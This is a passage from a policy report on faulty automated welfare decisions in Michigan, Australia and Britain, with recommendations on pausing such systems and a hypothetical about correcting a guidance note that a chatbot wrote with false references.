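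A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people share the money, which works out to roughly $6,700 each. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date, so others whom MiDAS had wrongly accused got nothing from it.

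### Australia's cancelled payments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the welfare system that Deloitte reviewed, went wrong because its software wasn't updated when the law changed. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations continued automatically without that step, which made them unlawful, and that the agencies had not caught the problem in their quality checks.

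Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. Each cancellation cost the person four weeks' income and forced them to reapply. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

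The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had draft legal advice about the problem in March 2024 but did not pause these cancellations until 4 July. The system then cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the law, and DEWR paused those cancellations in September. In February 2025 a letter still warned a job seeker of a cancellation that could no longer happen. DEWR told the public about the pause later that month and first wrote to the people affected on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause began.

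Social security law limits back payments, so the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations used a government compensation scheme instead. Staff reread the old records and repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information. They invited everyone else to send more information. By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,445 each. That is about four weeks of benefit.

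The Ombudsman judged this remedy unfair. DEWR wanted to pay only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the new discretion properly. Compensation often works this way, and some of the 964 might have lost their payments lawfully. But the test required people to find evidence about events up to three years earlier, after a delay that was DEWR's fault. In its first letter, DEWR did not tell them when or why it had cancelled their payments. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000. Some of them might not have been entitled to it, but DEWR would have avoided hundreds of individual inquiries.

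The 964 people were only some of those affected. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* now covers two wider groups. The first is people whose payments DEWR cancelled between April 2022 and December 2025 because they had refused or lost a job, and whose cases officials may have decided without using their discretion. The second is people who missed a requirement to get back in touch with employment services. An IT fault generally caused their payments to be cancelled too early, in some cases as far back as December 2020. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian article about an analysis that put the number of people with illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

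In October 2026, DEWR began inviting these people to claim compensation under rules that address several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR commits to invite people even when their eligibility is in doubt and not to ask for information it already holds. A written statement is usually enough to claim lost benefit, and further losses of up to A$250 need little evidence.

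The scheme still requires people to apply, so some of those owed money will miss out. It also excludes stress and humiliation unless they are connected to a personal injury, although the Ombudsman had wanted the department to consider them. By December 2026, most of the original 964 had received compensation, but repayment of the wider groups had barely begun.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

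HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit, generally to people who live in the country. To find parents who had moved abroad, it asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline records and list anyone who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families on this basis and then asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

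The travel records did not reliably show where people lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never travelled. Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled because of a serious illness, and HMRC wrote to them two years later (The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*). Other families had flown out and returned by ferry or train, which the records did not cover. People in Northern Ireland often flew out and came home through the Republic of Ireland, across a land border. HMRC eventually found that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish families it had investigated were eligible.

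HMRC had known about the limits of the data. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still had a job in Britain, about one match in eight. Those staff were not available in time for the full programme, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. HMRC used temporary workers instead and thought the payroll check was too complicated for them, so a workshop of operational and policy staff moved it to the end of the process. No senior official had overall responsibility for the programme.

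Two other changes made things worse. The matching now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the matching had begun. The form for people who had travelled to most European countries grew from 14 questions in the pilot to 73.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had decided on each suspension. But without the payroll records, those staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel match.

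According to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by 27 July 2026. It had found 14,400 families (61%) eligible and the other 9,300 ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out families whom the payroll check cleared later.

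HMRC realised around mid-October 2025 that something was wrong, because more and more families were phoning. Complaints about child benefit had not increased, so waiting for them would have delayed the discovery. HMRC still opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total. If those families resembled the rest, about 3,200 of them were eligible, and a prompt pause would have spared them an enquiry.

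After that, HMRC moved much faster than Australia or Michigan. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, and by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments automatically. Those families did not have to appeal or send anything. Other agencies should copy this, because one reliable check against records the agency already holds can clear thousands of people at once.

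HMRC's figures on the harm are less reassuring than HMRC suggests. People had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the low total it cited, £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026, partly reflects how few claimed. HMRC also couldn't calculate the average time families had waited for their money.

HMRC's first count of restored Child Benefit payments was wrong. Civil Service World reported it in January 2026 under the headline *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC later found recording errors and corrected its count of eligible families for that month to 13,100. An agency should have someone audit its progress figures before using them to show that a repair has worked.

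HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, starting with only 50 new ones a week. It had restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and arranged for a separate team to check the handling of every case. By late July it had closed about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries and found the family ineligible in almost half of those it had closed. That rate could still change a lot. In the first programme, the share of closed cases in which the family was ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% by February, because eligible families' cases closed sooner.

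### When to suspend a system

An agency that suspects a fault has to decide who will bear the risk while it investigates. In Australia, job seekers bore that risk for months, and the Ombudsman found that DEWR had chosen to pass it to them "rather than assuming the risk for itself" (InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*).

The British figures suggest that an agency can take on that risk at little cost. If HMRC had given every family four weeks to reply before suspending payments, 14,400 eligible families would have had time to answer before losing any money. At 2026–27 rates, four weeks of child benefit is about £108 for one child and £180 for two, so paying it to all 9,300 ineligible families would have cost between £1 million and £1.7 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. That is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates the programme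 saved. HMRC now gives people at least a month to reply.

An agency should therefore stop cutting off payments as soon as it has good reason to doubt that the decisions are lawful or the data sound. In a 2025 version of *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promised to stop decisions immediately if its secretary had "reasonable concerns" about their legality. The pause should cover the smallest group that is sure to include everyone at risk. If nobody can define that group, the pause should cover every adverse decision of that kind, while approvals continue. Senior managers should be able to order the pause without waiting for the review board to use its power to suspend.

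Keeping payments going is harder to defend when the sums are large and the agency could never get them back, as with a one-off grant to a suspected criminal gang. In that case the agency can hold the payment for a few days, with a named official responsible and a deadline set. A new claimant has no payments to continue, so the agency should make interim payments if the evidence so far suggests that the person will qualify.

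The agency should show that the new process works before it resumes making decisions. Duggan, then DEWR's secretary, made this a condition in August 2026 in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Two kinds of decision resumed on 26 October, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027. It plans to have people consider each job seeker's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. The British case suggests testing whether those people have the records they need to reach a different answer.

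### Correcting a document with a false author

An undeclared machine-written document can also affect many decisions. Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers use a guidance note on health conditions that come and go. According to the note, people with these conditions rarely need help with washing on most days. The agency's medical adviser signed it, but the provenance record shows that a chatbot wrote it and the adviser changed only the title. Three of the note's six references don't exist.

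The agency should withdraw the note that day, because caseworkers are still using it. It should keep a copy with a dated notice explaining which parts a machine wrote and which references are false, since people refused under the note may need to prove what it said. A published report should also stay available with such a notice. If the publisher replaces it with a corrected file, nobody can tell which version a decision relied on. If the only fault is a missing declaration and somebody has properly checked the content, marking the document is enough.

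Next, staff trace the decisions that relied on the note. They search for refusals that cite it or repeat its wording, then look for templates, training slides and software rules based on it. Suppose they find 340 refusals. Each may be an exclusion error, so the agency should sort the files by urgency, as it did with the missing letters.

A different doctor then redoes the medical analysis from the question and the evidence, without seeing the note's conclusion. The original adviser can explain what happened but has a reason to defend the result. Finally, the agency corrects the record to show who or what wrote each version, who checked it and when.

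The adviser may offer to replace the three false references with real ones, as Deloitte did in its corrected report. This would provide almost no evidence that the note's conclusion is right, because someone who looks only for support will usually find some. Suppose the note's claim is as likely to be false as true. If it is true, the adviser has a 95% chance of finding a study that supports it. If it is false, the chance might still be 80%, because a large literature includes weak and mistaken studies. Finding one raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). The second doctor's work is a better test, because that doctor must also weigh the contrary studies and is free to reach a different answer.

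If the second doctor finds that people with these conditions often need help on most days, the agency should reopen all 340 refusals. If the doctor independently reaches the same conclusion as the note, the agency can issue new guidance under that doctor's name. It should still re-examine a random sample of the refusals, because a caseworker may have used a sound general rule to avoid asking how often a particular claimant needed help.
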